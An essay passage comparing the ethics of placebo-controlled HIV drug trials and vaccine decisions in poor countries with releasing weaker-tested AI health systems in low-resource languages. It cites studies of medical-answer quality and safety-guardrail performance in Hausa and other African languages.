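# Whether AI safety standards may differ between wealthy and low-resource settings

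## The dispute over placebo trials in poor countries

An AI system may reach people in a poor country, or in a poor district of a rich one, with less testing and weaker safeguards than wealthier users would get. Whoever approves such a release has to decide whether its possible benefits there justify the difference. Medical researchers argued over a similar question in 1997 and 1998, when US government agencies were paying for drug trials in Africa and Asia that they could not have run at home.

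### The long course and the short one

The trials concerned the transmission of HIV from mother to child. *Reduction of maternal-infant transmission of human immunodeficiency virus type 1 with zidovudine treatment* (Connor, Sperling, Gelber and colleagues, 1994) reported a drug regimen that prevented much of this transmission. Its trial, ACTG 076, enrolled 477 pregnant women with HIV in the United States and France. One group received zidovudine, an antiretroviral drug also called AZT, and the other received a placebo, an inactive preparation that looks like the drug.

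The zidovudine regimen was demanding. A woman began between the 14th and 34th week of pregnancy and took the drug by mouth five times a day, then received it through a drip during labour. Her newborn took it every six hours for six weeks. The researchers estimated that 8.3% of infants in the zidovudine group had HIV at 18 months, against 25.5% in the placebo group, a reduction of about two-thirds. They stopped the trial early and offered the drug to every woman still in it, and the US Public Health Service recommended the regimen within the year.

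Few poor countries could adopt the regimen. It cost about $800 per woman, when health spending in sub-Saharan Africa averaged $11 a head per year (Msamanga and Fawzi, 1997, *The Double Burden of HIV Infection and Tuberculosis in Sub-Saharan Africa*). A price cut alone would not have solved the problem, because many pregnant women in these countries first saw a health worker late in pregnancy, and delivery rooms often had no means of giving a drug by drip (Cox, 1998, *CDC/Thai Vertical Transmission Results Silence Critics*). In June 1994, officials from the World Health Organization, the United Nations and the US health agencies met in Geneva to plan trials of a simpler regimen, and chose to compare short courses of zidovudine with placebo.

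Public Citizen, a US consumer advocacy group, counted 16 subsequent trials in developing countries and objected to 15 of them because some or all of the women in those 15 got no treatment of proven value. It set out its objections in *Letter Concerning Funding of Unethical Trials Which Administer Placebos to HIV-infected Pregnant Women* (1997), addressed to the US health secretary, Donna Shalala. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded seven of the 15, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) funded two, and other governments and the UN AIDS programme paid for the remaining six. Several of the trials tested vitamin A, vaginal washing or immune globulin instead of zidovudine, so Public Citizen's objection covered trials in which women received an unproven measure as well as those in which women received a placebo.

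### The charge of a double standard

In September 1997 two Public Citizen physicians, Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, took the complaint to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They argued, according to Public Citizen's *Press Release on Editorial in NEJM on U.S. Double Standard on HIV Research* (1997), that the researchers had picked the wrong comparator, the alternative against which a treatment is judged. Since a drug that worked already existed, they said, the sponsors should have tested short courses against something close to the 076 regimen, so that every woman in the trial got an effective drug. An NIH-funded Harvard University trial in Thailand was already comparing three short regimens with a long one. Lurie and Wolfe also published a new analysis of the 076 data suggesting that shorter treatment might have worked as well as longer treatment. If so, they reasoned, nobody could seriously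 doubt that a short course would beat a placebo.

Both of the comparable trials then running in the United States gave antiretroviral drugs to all the women enrolled. Lurie and Wolfe considered the contrast with the placebo trials a double standard, meaning a weaker rule for one group than for another without a relevant difference between them. Defenders of the placebo trials thought there was a relevant difference.

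An editorial in the same issue, Angell's *The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World* (1997), made the charge more sharply. Angell began with equipoise, the rule that researchers may compare two treatments only if they have no good reason to think one is better. After 1994, they had good reason to think treatment was better than placebo. Angell also cited the Declaration of Helsinki, the international code for medical research, which then promised the "best proven" treatment to every patient in a study, including those in control groups. The sponsors had in effect replaced this with a local standard of care, and Angell warned that this could expose poor populations to research that sponsors could not carry out in their own countries.

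The editorial compared the sponsors' reasoning with the defence of the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service followed 412 poor African-American men with syphilis from 1932 to 1972 and left them untreated even after penicillin became widely available. Defenders of that study had also argued that the men would probably have gone without treatment anyway. Two AIDS specialists resigned from the journal's editorial board over the comparison (Studdert and Brennan, 1998, *Clinical trials in developing countries*). Even Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist who opposed the placebo design, thought the analogy was poor, because the Tuskegee researchers had lied to the men by telling them they were getting treatment.

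Angell thought a placebo group in a poor country could sometimes be defended. The same issue carried a Ugandan trial of drugs to prevent tuberculosis in people with HIV, in which some participants had received placebo. Angell considered this defensible only because experts still disagreed about whether the drugs worked in such patients. Angell did not accept the defence that Ugandans ordinarily went without the drugs, and on this reasoning poverty cannot excuse a lower level of care.

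Public Citizen estimated that the researchers could have prevented 1,504 infant deaths. Some 10,028 women in the 15 trials would get no proven treatment, and Public Citizen multiplied that number by 15 percentage points, the gap between the transmission rates without zidovudine (22.6%) and with it (7.6%) in an update of the 076 results. It assumed that none of the unproven measures worked, that every woman could have had the full benefit of the long regimen, and that every infection would end in death. The placebo groups alone account for 714 of the infections. Both totals also depend on comparing the trials with hypothetical ones in which everybody gets an effective drug. The placebo groups lost nothing compared with having no trial, which is what most of these women would otherwise have had.

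*Placebo-controlled trials on human subjects in developing countries draw criticism* (Saha, 1998) reports a talk in which Lurie agreed that women on placebo were no worse off than they would have been outside the trial, but denied that this was a justification. Some people in the United States also get little medical care. If their deprivation set the standard, researchers could give them nothing as well.

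### The defence

Harold Varmus and David Satcher, the directors of the NIH and the CDC, replied in the same journal two weeks later with *Ethical complexities of conducting research in developing countries* (1997). They accepted that using poor people to test drugs meant only for rich countries would be plainly wrong, but argued that these trials were looking for a treatment the host countries could use. Nobody had shown that the 076 regimen worked in such settings, and the host countries could not afford it. Varmus and Satcher argued that a placebo group would show definitively whether the drug was safe and effective where doctors would use it. Host governments had backed the research, and they thought the comparison with Tuskegee unfair.

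Much of this defence relied on the phrase "standard of care". The NIH and the CDC had already told their critics that the standard of care for pregnant women with HIV at the trial sites included no preventive treatment, so the placebo groups were getting the normal care there. But the phrase can mean either the treatment patients receive or the treatment they are owed, and a claim that is true in the first sense may be false in the second. Even the first sense is ambiguous, because it depends on who counts as a local patient. The South African epidemiologist Salim Abdool Karim told the *Mail & Guardian* that South Africa had two standards of care. Most private hospitals offered the American regimen, but at most rural public hospitals the standard was no treatment.

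Part of the defence of the placebo trials was that the regimen was unproven in poor countries. The 1994 US recommendations had cautioned that the results applied directly only to women like those in the original trial. Angell replied that people everywhere probably respond alike to a drug unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Breastfeeding was such a reason in much of Africa. Most women with HIV in Côte d'Ivoire, for instance, breastfed, and HIV also passes through breast milk, so a child protected by the drug at birth might still catch the virus months later. Lurie admitted that breastfeeding could matter and complained that the placebo trials were not addressing it, though the CDC's trial in Côte d'Ivoire did enrol women who breastfed. This part of the defence was much weaker in Thailand, where the women in the CDC's trial received infant formula.

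Local support was also less complete than claimed. Public Citizen obtained an internal CDC memo from January 1995 which recorded that some Ivorian physicians and important Ivorian collaborators were uncomfortable with the placebo. Lurie and Wolfe found that only two of nine committee members were present for the vote on the Ivorian trial, and that a new committee in Ethiopia had approved another trial by six votes to five. Lurie suspected that the local scientists who did agree had faced a choice between a placebo trial and no trial.

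### Two different questions

The dispute was partly scientific. Lurie wanted to know whether a short course kept most or all of the benefit of the long one, while the sponsors wanted to know whether it was better than no treatment, since most of the women had none.

A trial that compares a short course of zidovudine with a long one does not by itself answer the sponsors' question, because it does not show how much good the short course does compared with no drug. Suppose that 12% of infants catch HIV on the short course and 8% on the long. If 24% would have caught the virus without any drug, the short course has halved the risk. If the untreated rate in that place is 14%, it has done very little. Estimates of the untreated rate ran from 13% to 48%, so either case was possible. Louise Kuhn, a public health researcher at Columbia University, also argued that if every group gets some zidovudine,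 nobody can say whether the rates are lower than they would have been without it. The sponsors' side also feared losing a useful treatment. *It is not just about "the trial"* explains their argument that, with the 076 regimen as comparator, researchers might reject a new regimen that was less effective but still did a great deal of good.

A placebo trial also needed far fewer women than a trial to show that two effective treatments gave similar results. For the CDC's placebo trial in Bangkok, the planners wanted 392 women, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in transmission from 24% to 12%, according to CDC's *Administration of Zidovudine During Late Pregnancy and Delivery to Prevent Perinatal HIV Transmission* (1998). A trial comparing two effective treatments has to set a tolerance, say four percentage points, and rule out any larger gap. By the usual formula, with transmission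 at 8% on the long course, that takes roughly 1,400 women even if the two courses are equally good.

Lurie replied that researchers should then enrol more women, and Public Citizen added that the drug was cheap compared with the cost of the trials and that its manufacturer had usually supplied it free. The Harvard trial shows that sponsors could sometimes manage without a placebo. Studdert and Brennan, whose own university committee had reviewed the trial, gave two reasons why the committee rejected a placebo design. A comparison of regimens could meet the study's main aims, and the committee had heard that something like the 076 regimen would soon be widely available in Thailand. They would not predict what the committee would have decided if no other design had been feasible.

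The sponsors seem to have been right that a placebo group was the quickest and surest way to learn whether a short course of treatment worked better than none. But this does not by itself show that the women in that group should have gone without treatment for the sake of a quicker answer.

### The Thai result

On 18 February 1998, the Thai health ministry and the CDC announced the results of the Bangkok trial. Women in the treated group had taken zidovudine tablets twice a day from the 36th week of pregnancy and every three hours during labour. Their infants were not given the drug. Of the 397 women in the trial, those on zidovudine passed HIV to an estimated 9.2% of their infants and those on placebo to 18.6%, a reduction of 51%, with a margin of error from 15% to 71%. The final figures, in *Short-Course Zidovudine for Perinatal HIV-1 Transmission in Bangkok, Thailand* (1999), were nearly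 the same. The short course cost about $50. CDC's *Short-Course Regimen of AZT Proven Effective in Reducing Perinatal HIV Transmission* (1998) announced that all women in the Ivorian trial would now be offered the short course, and that advice for American women, who had the more effective long course, would not change.

The Bangkok figures also supported the sponsors' distrust of old records. In 1993 and 1994, untreated women at the same two hospitals had passed on the virus in 24.2% of cases. The rate in the placebo group was 18.6%, and nobody knew why it was lower. If the researchers had compared the treated women with those earlier patients instead of a placebo group, an ineffective drug could have appeared to cut transmission by almost a quarter.

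Studdert and Brennan noted that both sides claimed vindication. In the placebo group 35 infants had tested positive for HIV, against 17 in the treated group, so the drug would probably have spared about half of those 35. But some 20,000 women with HIV gave birth in Thailand each year, and at the trial's rates the short course could prevent around 1,900 infections among their children annually. Someone who judges the trial by total lives saved will readily favor it. Angell's rule, however, is meant to stop researchers from failing their current patients for the sake of later ones, so a good result cannot refute it. We also cannot tell from the result what a trial without a placebo would have found, or how much later.

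In *Should research ethics change at the border?*, McNeill (1998) admitted to being caught between the two positions. McNeill wrote that the Thai finding made any further placebo groups in such studies unethical, even in poor countries, but left open whether the earlier ones had been unethical from the start.

It did change the range of alternatives. In July 1998 Public Citizen's *Health Group Attacks Second Generation of Unethical Perinatal Trials in Africa* criticized planned trials in which some women would not have received even the short course, and the researchers changed at least two of the designs before the trials began. The wider argument moved on to the care that guidelines should require for control groups, and to exploitation. Dickson (2002) found that US and British ethics bodies were still working through the first question. Annas and Grodin (1998) considered exploitation the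 central issue in the dispute, in *Human rights and maternal-fetal HIV transmission prevention trials in Africa*.

### From a trial to a release

The Bangkok trial drew criticism despite having many formal safeguards. Its protocol fixed the dose, the number of women and the outcome to be measured, which was whether the infant had HIV at six months. Committees in Thailand and at the CDC approved the plan, and the women gave written consent. A monitoring board that included a senior Thai health official oversaw the trial, and the data were reviewed twice before it ended.

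Developers often release AI systems without any of this. They can open a health chatbot to a new country without writing a protocol or asking an ethics committee, and there may be no date by which anyone has to decide whether to continue. Often there is no control group either. If patients at a clinic do better after the system arrives, its backers will be tempted to credit it, but the unexplained fall in transmission at the Bangkok hospitals is a reason to distrust such claims. Users may not know that evidence is missing. A woman who joins a trial signs a form stating that she is in a study, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a sick child may reasonably suppose that somebody has already checked its answers in that language.

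AI releases also differ from the zidovudine trials in who receives the lower standard. In the trials it was the control group, for the sake of a comparison. When a developer releases a second-best AI system, every user receives it. In that respect the system resembles the short course more than the placebo, since the short course was a cheaper and probably weaker treatment for people who could not get the best one. Public Citizen did not object to short courses as such, and by the summer of 1998 it was demanding them for women in African trials. By then, though, researchers had measured what a short course did. Varmus and Satcher defended the placebo groups on the ground that they would give poor countries a reliable answer, and a developer who releases a system without collecting evidence cannot make the same defence.

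## Identifying what is lower in the poorer setting

As with the zidovudine trials, anyone who alleges a double standard in an AI release has to show that the approver applied a weaker rule. Showing that a rich country would have refused the system is not enough, because the same rule can lead to different decisions when the facts differ.

### One rule with two verdicts

It helps to write the rule down. Let *b* be the benefit that people can expect from a treatment or an AI system, and *h* the harm, both measured against what they would otherwise have. Then:

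Release if *b* − *h* > *t*, and if the evidence about *b* and *h* has at least strength *s*.

Here *t* is the margin by which benefit must exceed harm, and *s* is the strength of evidence that the approver requires.

Suppose a chatbot that advises parents whether a sick child needs a hospital is right 80 times in 100. In a city where parents can ring a nurse who is right 95 times in 100, replacing the nurse with the chatbot would mean 15 more wrong answers per 100 calls. In a district where parents can only guess, and are right 60 times in 100, using the chatbot would mean 20 fewer wrong answers per 100 cases. An approver could refuse it in the city and allow it in the district without changing *t* or *s*. But the decision depends on choosing the right alternative to compare it with, which is a separate problem.

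Now suppose the approver requires 1,000 test conversations in English before English speakers can use the chatbot, but none in Hausa before Hausa speakers can. Hausa is a low-resource language, meaning little text exists in it for training and testing AI models. The approver has lowered *s* for Hausa speakers, which introduces a second rule. Accepting a smaller net benefit, or a net loss, for one group would lower *t* and also introduce a second rule.

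*s* does not have to be fixed. Regulators sometimes accept weaker evidence for a vaccine during an epidemic because more people would die if they waited, and an approver might do the same wherever sick people have no other help. This is still one rule if the approver would accept the same evidence for rich people in the same danger. One way to check is to write the rule without naming a country or an income group and see whether it still leads to the same verdict.

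### A vaccine withdrawn in the United States

The history of RotaShield shows that one rule can lead to very different verdicts. RotaShield was a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in small children. US regulators licensed it in August 1998. By July 1999 they had reports of 15 vaccinated infants with intussusception, a blockage in which the bowel folds in on itself, and the CDC advised doctors to suspend use of the vaccine. In October the CDC's advisory committee withdrew its recommendation, and the manufacturer, Wyeth, stopped making the vaccine.

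The complication was rare. *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* (Murphy et al., 2001) estimated that a national programme would cause one case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated, or 106 to 214 cases per million.

*Global Illness and Deaths Caused by Rotavirus Disease in Children* (Parashar, Hummelman and colleagues, 2003) estimates that a child's risk of dying of rotavirus by the age of five was 1 in 48,680 in high-income countries and 1 in 205 in low-income ones. Nearly every child in the world catches the virus, but children in poor countries die of it more often, possibly because fewer of them get rehydration treatment and more of them are malnourished.

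Per million children, those risks come to about 21 deaths in rich countries and 4,900 in poor ones. If the vaccine prevents half of these deaths, it saves about 10 lives per million in a rich country and 2,400 in a poor one. Even if every infant in the poor country who develops intussusception dies because no surgeon is near, the vaccine would kill up to 214 infants per million and still save a net 2,200 lives or more. It would prevent more deaths than it caused even if it prevented only one rotavirus death in 20. Parashar and colleagues counted about 440,000 deaths a year. The regional figures for 2000 in *Estimated global and regional causes of deaths from diarrhoea in children* add up to about 316,000, but this later, lower estimate makes little difference to the comparison.

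The American decision was closer than the withdrawal suggests. About one American child in 73 (some 13,700 per million) went to hospital with rotavirus by the age of five, and in trials the vaccine had prevented almost all such admissions. An approver who only weighed hospital stays against bowel obstructions might have kept the vaccine. The committee in effect required a large margin, a *t* well above zero. That is reasonable for a product that doctors give to healthy babies in a country where a child with diarrhoea can usually get to a good hospital. But a net saving of 2,200 lives per million would exceed almost any margin, so even the strict American rule would have favoured the vaccine in the poorest countries.

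CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* acknowledged that the decision might not suit places where the disease did more damage. The bioethicist Charles Weijer went further, calling it "imperialistic" to transfer the American standard to a country where 1 in 200 children die of rotavirus, according to *Vaccines enter battle against an intestinal virus*. Yet once Wyeth stopped production, no other government could choose to use the vaccine. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommended two successor vaccines for Europe and the Americas in 2006 and for all children in 2009, according to *Removing the Age Restrictions for Rotavirus Vaccination* (Patel, Clark and colleagues, 2012).

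In *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost*, Bhan and Green (2011) think the withdrawal was prudent in the United States, but that the failure to test RotaShield further and use it elsewhere may have led to millions of deaths. Rotavirus deaths over ten years come to roughly four million, so preventing millions would have required the vaccine to reach most of the children at risk and work well in them. The number of preventable deaths was probably smaller, though still very large.

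The evidence for poor countries was weaker than the arithmetic suggests, because the estimate of harm came from American infants and such estimates do not always apply elsewhere. *Global Experience With Rotavirus Vaccines* reports a small extra risk of intussusception from a later vaccine, Rotarix, in several high- and middle-income countries but no significant increase in seven African ones. RotaShield's benefit exceeded its harm by so much that rough local evidence would have been enough, but few AI systems are likely to have that wide a margin.

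Researchers now publish separate comparisons of vaccine benefits and risks for poorer countries. In *Mortality reduction benefits and intussusception risks of rotavirus vaccination*, Clark and colleagues (2019) modelled the current rotavirus vaccines in 135 low- and middle-income countries. They estimated that vaccination would prevent 74,000 rotavirus deaths and cause 201 deaths, with one extra case of intussusception per 46,000 children.

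### Antibiotics for every child

The two sides disagreed about who was applying the double standard with azithromycin, an antibiotic. In the MORDOR trial, researchers gave it twice a year to children under five in parts of Malawi, Niger and Tanzania, whether or not the children were ill. Fewer of them died than children in communities that received a placebo, although the difference was statistically significant at only one of the three sites. Bacteria resistant to the drug also became more common.

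For *Ethical challenges in mass drug administration for reducing childhood mortality*, Alasmar, Kong and colleagues (2022) interviewed researchers, funders, ethicists and others involved in such programmes. Critics said that nobody would accept mass antibiotics in New York or Paris. Supporters replied that people in rich countries take antibiotics for acne and demand them for a child's earache, yet worry about resistance when the children are in Niger. Some interviewees thought the programmes were obligatory, while others thought they were impermissible.

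The comparison with Paris does not prove a double standard, because the same rule would support using the drug in Niger but not in Paris, where so few small children die that it could save hardly any. WHO guidance follows this reasoning by limiting the programmes to places where more than 60 infants or 80 children under five die per 1,000 live births. A rich country with such death rates would also qualify.

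A researcher from a poorer country made the more serious complaint that people in poor countries "make do with what we have" when there is not enough research. That complaint describes a lower *s*. Nobody knows how azithromycin prevents these deaths, and another researcher warned that a programme is very hard to stop once it starts.

The supporters' complaint also has force. If rich countries tolerate some resistance in order to treat minor ailments but not to save poor children's lives, they are holding those children to a stricter rule than they apply to themselves, and the children are worse off for it.

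Azithromycin also shows a weakness in the test. Resistance spreads through a population and may hurt people who never took the drug, but *b* − *h* subtracts their losses from the treated children's gains as though they were the same people. The size of the loss is also uncertain. One funder said that nobody could say how much resistance is too much, and without that figure an approver cannot calculate *h*. Two people who accept the same rule may therefore disagree about whether to approve the drug.

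### What can be lower in an AI release

Poorer users of an AI system can get worse service or less protection than richer ones in at least six ways. The developer may test the system less, or may supply a weaker model because it is cheaper or works without the internet. The same model may perform worse in the users' language. There may be nobody to check its answers, where in a richer country a nurse would. The developer may not look for errors after release, and people whom the system harms may have nowhere to complain or seek compensation.

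A weaker model, worse performance in the local language and a lack of human review all reduce the benefit or increase the harm. The system may still be much better than the local alternative, so these differences can be compatible with a single rule for both settings. But without tests, nobody knows what the benefit and harm are, and without monitoring, they remain unknown after release. Redress mainly determines who bears the harm. Without it, a family that receives a bad answer bears the harm itself, however good the average result.

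An approver should therefore worry more about an untested system than about a cheap one. Unfortunately the cheap systems are often the untested ones.

### Medical answers in Hausa

*Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, July 2026) examined whether AI models that give sound medical answers in English also do so in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. The study tested five local models, small enough to run offline on modest hardware, and one frontier model, Google's Gemini, which users reach over the internet. Two of the local models had extra medical training.

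The researchers wrote twelve questions in English, four each on malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, and a fluent speaker wrote matching versions in Hausa. For each disease, one question asked about treatment, one described an emergency, one invited a dangerous answer, and one asked whether a traditional remedy would be enough. In one question, a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months asks whether to stop the drugs. The right answer is no, because stopping early breeds resistant tuberculosis.

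Two fluent Hausa speakers scored all 128 responses against Nigerian treatment guidelines, and neither saw the other's scores. Correct answers scored 2, vague or partial answers 1, and wrong or unintelligible answers 0. Actively harmful answers, such as recommending chloroquine for malaria, scored −1.

The five local models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. The best of them, Gemma 2, fell from 1.83 to 0.67. The frontier model averaged 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa, and the raters judged none of its answers harmful. Scores fell for all three diseases, most steeply for sickle cell disease, where the average across all models dropped from 1.85 to −0.30. One medical model timed out on most of the Hausa questions, and a general-purpose model, Llama 3.1, sometimes answered in Swahili.

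An average near zero can combine very different failures. People will probably ignore gibberish but may act on a fluent wrong answer. The raters disagreed about how to count the gibberish. They agreed well on correctness, with a kappa of 0.70 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), but the kappa for harm was only 0.22. Nearly all of the 22 disputed answers were garbled or evasive replies to emergencies. One rater considered these harmful because the patient would not learn to go to hospital, and the other did not. In the raw scores, 38% of the local models' Hausa answers were rated harmful, against 5% in English. The researchers then decided to count failing to give urgent advice in an emergency as harm, re-examined the disputed answers, and arrived at 25% for Hausa.

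Part of this disagreement is about what a garbled reply should be compared with. A parent who gets one is worse off than a parent who gets good advice, but compared with a parent who has no chatbot, they have lost only time, which matters a great deal in some emergencies and very little otherwise. Neither harm figure can be used for *h* until this comparison is chosen.

The comparison with the frontier model rests on only eight responses, four in each language, because service errors wiped out the rest. The other 120 of the 128 responses came from five models answering 24 questions each. The published averages are possible only if all eight frontier responses concerned tuberculosis. On the tuberculosis questions alone, the local models averaged about 0.05 in Hausa and the frontier model averaged 1.75, so the gap is still wide. But the study cannot show that the frontier model handles questions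 about malaria or sickle cell disease in Hausa, and the local models did worst on sickle cell disease.

Neither rater had clinical qualifications, and one question also used a Yoruba word for the remedy instead of a Hausa one. The second rater scored the local models at 0.18 in Hausa, so whether they are harmful on average depends on the rater. The fall in scores from English to Hausa is much too large to depend on the rater.

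Gabriel and colleagues conclude that the fault lies in the class of model rather than the language. More precisely, it lies in the combination of the two, since the same small models did well in English. English test results are therefore a poor guide to how these models perform in Hausa. An approver who saw only the average of 1.57 would have had reasonable evidence for English speakers and almost none for Hausa speakers.

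### Larger tests in other languages

Much larger studies have found the same pattern, at least on exam-style questions. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 models in 12 languages, and nearly all of them did markedly worse in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu than in the language of the original questions. The team also trained small models on medical material in many languages, which raised their scores by nearly 40% on average and more than threefold in some low-resource languages. A developer who offers a poor model in Hausa or Yoruba may therefore be able to offer a better one on the same hardware.

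Models may also report uncertainty less often in low-resource languages. *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar et al., 2025) instructed models to indicate when they were unsure of a medical answer. One small model, Phi-4-mini, did this 91% of the time in Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali, but only about 25% in four low-resource languages, including Hausa.

All these tests concern ordinary medical questions. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and that safeguard can weaken in translation too. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, October 2026) reports tests in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Zulu. The tests used harmless and harmful requests built around local situations, and native speakers checked the situations, labels and translations.

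Some of the tests covered guardrail models, which screen requests before the main model answers. Nearly half of these models scored 53.1 or less out of 100 on telling harmful requests from harmless ones in the African languages. Since about half of the requests were harmful, random guessing would have scored around 50. Some guardrails, such as Llama Guard, mostly let harmful requests through, while others mostly blocked harmless ones.

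Azime and colleagues also used another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to grade full replies on how safely they handled a request and how well they were written. The first two models below run on their companies' servers. The other four are small enough to run locally, and AfriqueQwen3.5 is adapted to African languages.

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Writing, African languages | Writing, English |
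|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 46.3 | 82.2 | 24.2 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

Llama 3.1 was also in the Hausa study, where most of the local models were about two years old. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 are newer, so the problem persists in newer small models. The top score warrants some caution because OpenAI made both the judge and the winning model, though people checked a sample of the grades.

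Many of the weaker models failed to help with harmful requests only because their replies were broken or incomplete. If a developer counted every unhelpful reply as a refusal, a model that wrote worse would appear safer, even though it would also be useless to a person with an honest question.

Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only 35% to 55% in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. The test used just 14 requests per language, and its keyword check could miss refusals that weren't in English.

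### How high the wealthy standard is

So far the wealthy standard has meant good performance in English. In the United States, it seldom includes proof that a medical AI system helps patients, although accusations of a double standard often assume that rich countries insist on this. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by 5 December 2025 and found registered trials for 34. Only three of those trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but three of the registered trials.

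Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The older product may never have had a trial either. The count probably misses some evidence, since manufacturers do not publish all their studies and the team searched only for registered trials. The team also did not examine devices without AI, which may be no better tested. Even so, a developer who releases a diagnostic tool in Kenya without a trial of patient outcomes is usually not departing from American practice.

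This weakens the charge of a double standard but doesn't make the release acceptable, because the American requirement may itself be too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system widely used in American hospitals, which missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. American patients have other protection when a system fails, including doctors who can overrule it and an FDA database of reported injuries and malfunctions. The same thin evidence before release leaves patients more exposed where a clinic has one nurse and no regulator collects reports.

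Developers also use American clearance to sell their devices in countries whose regulators cannot assess AI themselves, which is why Abulibdeh and colleagues call it a "de facto passport". A health ministry that accepts this clearance may believe that it is protecting its own citizens to the American standard. But 23 of the 34 trials took place only in the United States, and none reported results by language. The FDA's evidence on benefit and harm therefore comes mostly from American patients in American hospitals, and it is weaker evidence for the ministry's own patients.

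## Choosing what to compare the AI system with

The release rule measures benefit and harm against what people would otherwise have, so its result depends on which alternative the approver uses for comparison. An approver can compare an AI system with what people in a district get now, which may be nothing (the status quo comparator), or with the best system or treatment known to work anywhere in the world (the best proven comparator). The attainable comparator lies between these and is the best alternative that the developer, a funder or the government could provide in the district at reasonable cost. The two sides in the zidovudine dispute argued mostly about the first two comparators. Much of the later work in research ethics has tried to define what is attainable.

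### What people get now

The argument for comparing an AI system with the status quo is that people may be left with the status quo if the system is refused. In 2001 the drug company Discovery Laboratories wanted to test Surfaxin, a drug for newborns with failing lungs, in poor Latin American communities where intensive care units were badly equipped and had no drugs of this type. The company offered to modernise the units for every baby in the trial, then give half of them Surfaxin and the other half, about 325 babies, a placebo. Robert Temple of the FDA pointed out that every baby would gain, because all of them would get better care and half would also get the drug. After fierce criticism, the company redesigned the trial and moved it to the United States. Someone who compares the original trial with the status quo will conclude that the critics only deprived some very sick babies of treatment.

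*The Challenge of Discharging Research Ethics Duties in Resource-Constrained Settings* defends a study in Uganda on similar grounds, although no effective treatment was available there. It argues that without the study, nobody would have had the figures needed to shame an indifferent government into changing its policy. But it also holds that the investigators had a duty to press for the treatment and supply it to participants as soon as they could.

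The fullest reply comes from the philosopher Alex London. *Justice and the Human Development Approach to International Research* (London 2005) argues that using the status quo as the comparator assumes that people are entitled to no more than they have. That may be true, but it needs an argument, and the comparison leaves out the facts the argument would depend on. London borrows an example from the economist Amartya Sen. In the early 1980s, food production fell by 11 or 12% in Sudan and Ethiopia, and both countries had massive famines. It fell by 17% in Botswana and 38% in Zimbabwe, but neither had a famine, because their governments supported the incomes of the people affected and brought in food. Someone who took hunger in Sudan as the baseline would have missed that a government could have prevented it.

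Comparing an AI system with the status quo also holds developers to the lowest standard where people are worst off. Bærøe, Miyata-Sturm and Henden (2020), in *How to achieve trustworthy artificial intelligence for health*, expect people to tolerate more risk from AI when their present situation is harder to bear. Their example is AI that looks after elderly people, which may replace a workforce that does the job well in a rich country but reach people whom nobody looks after in a poor one. If the AI gives worse care than a person would, the same ethical framework could reject it in the rich country and approve it in the poor one. Bærøe and colleagues therefore want shared rules that do not vary with context, at least until poorer countries have had time to build their own institutions.

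### The best proven anywhere

The best proven comparator does not vary with context. Steel, in *International Research Ethics*, a lecture from the NIH's bioethics department, lists the reasons its supporters give: researchers should avoid preventable harm, treat participants equally, follow universal standards and never use people merely as a means. Requiring the same care everywhere also prevents sponsors from saving money by looking for the place with the least. The worry is realistic. Marouf and Esplin (2015), in *Setting a Minimum Standard of Care in Clinical Trials*, report that the number of clinical trials in India fell by 93% after the government acted to stop unnecessary deaths in them. They believe the trials moved to other poor countries with weaker regulators.

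But a strict version of this comparator would rule out most research on cheaper treatments, including research its supporters want. London (2001), in *Equipoise and International Human-Subjects Research*, describes a dilemma. If researchers think a cheap treatment may be as good as the best one, they can test it in a rich country and need not involve poor patients. If they expect it to be worse, giving it to anyone in the trial means knowingly providing inferior care, and the trial would be wrong anywhere. Angell's preferred design, which compared a short course of zidovudine with the long one, had the second problem, because everyone expected the women on the short course to do worse.

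It is also unclear how much "best" should cover. Benatar (2002), in *Reflections and recommendations on research ethics in developing countries*, asks why the requirement should apply only to drugs. If cost does not justify a weaker drug, it is hard to see why it would justify weaker nursing, hospitals or follow-up. The same question arises for a triage chatbot. The best proven way to decide whether a feverish child needs a hospital is probably an experienced doctor with a laboratory nearby, and no system that runs on a village health worker's phone will match that. An approver who required that standard would reject every such system and leave the child with whatever care was available before.

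### What the guidelines require

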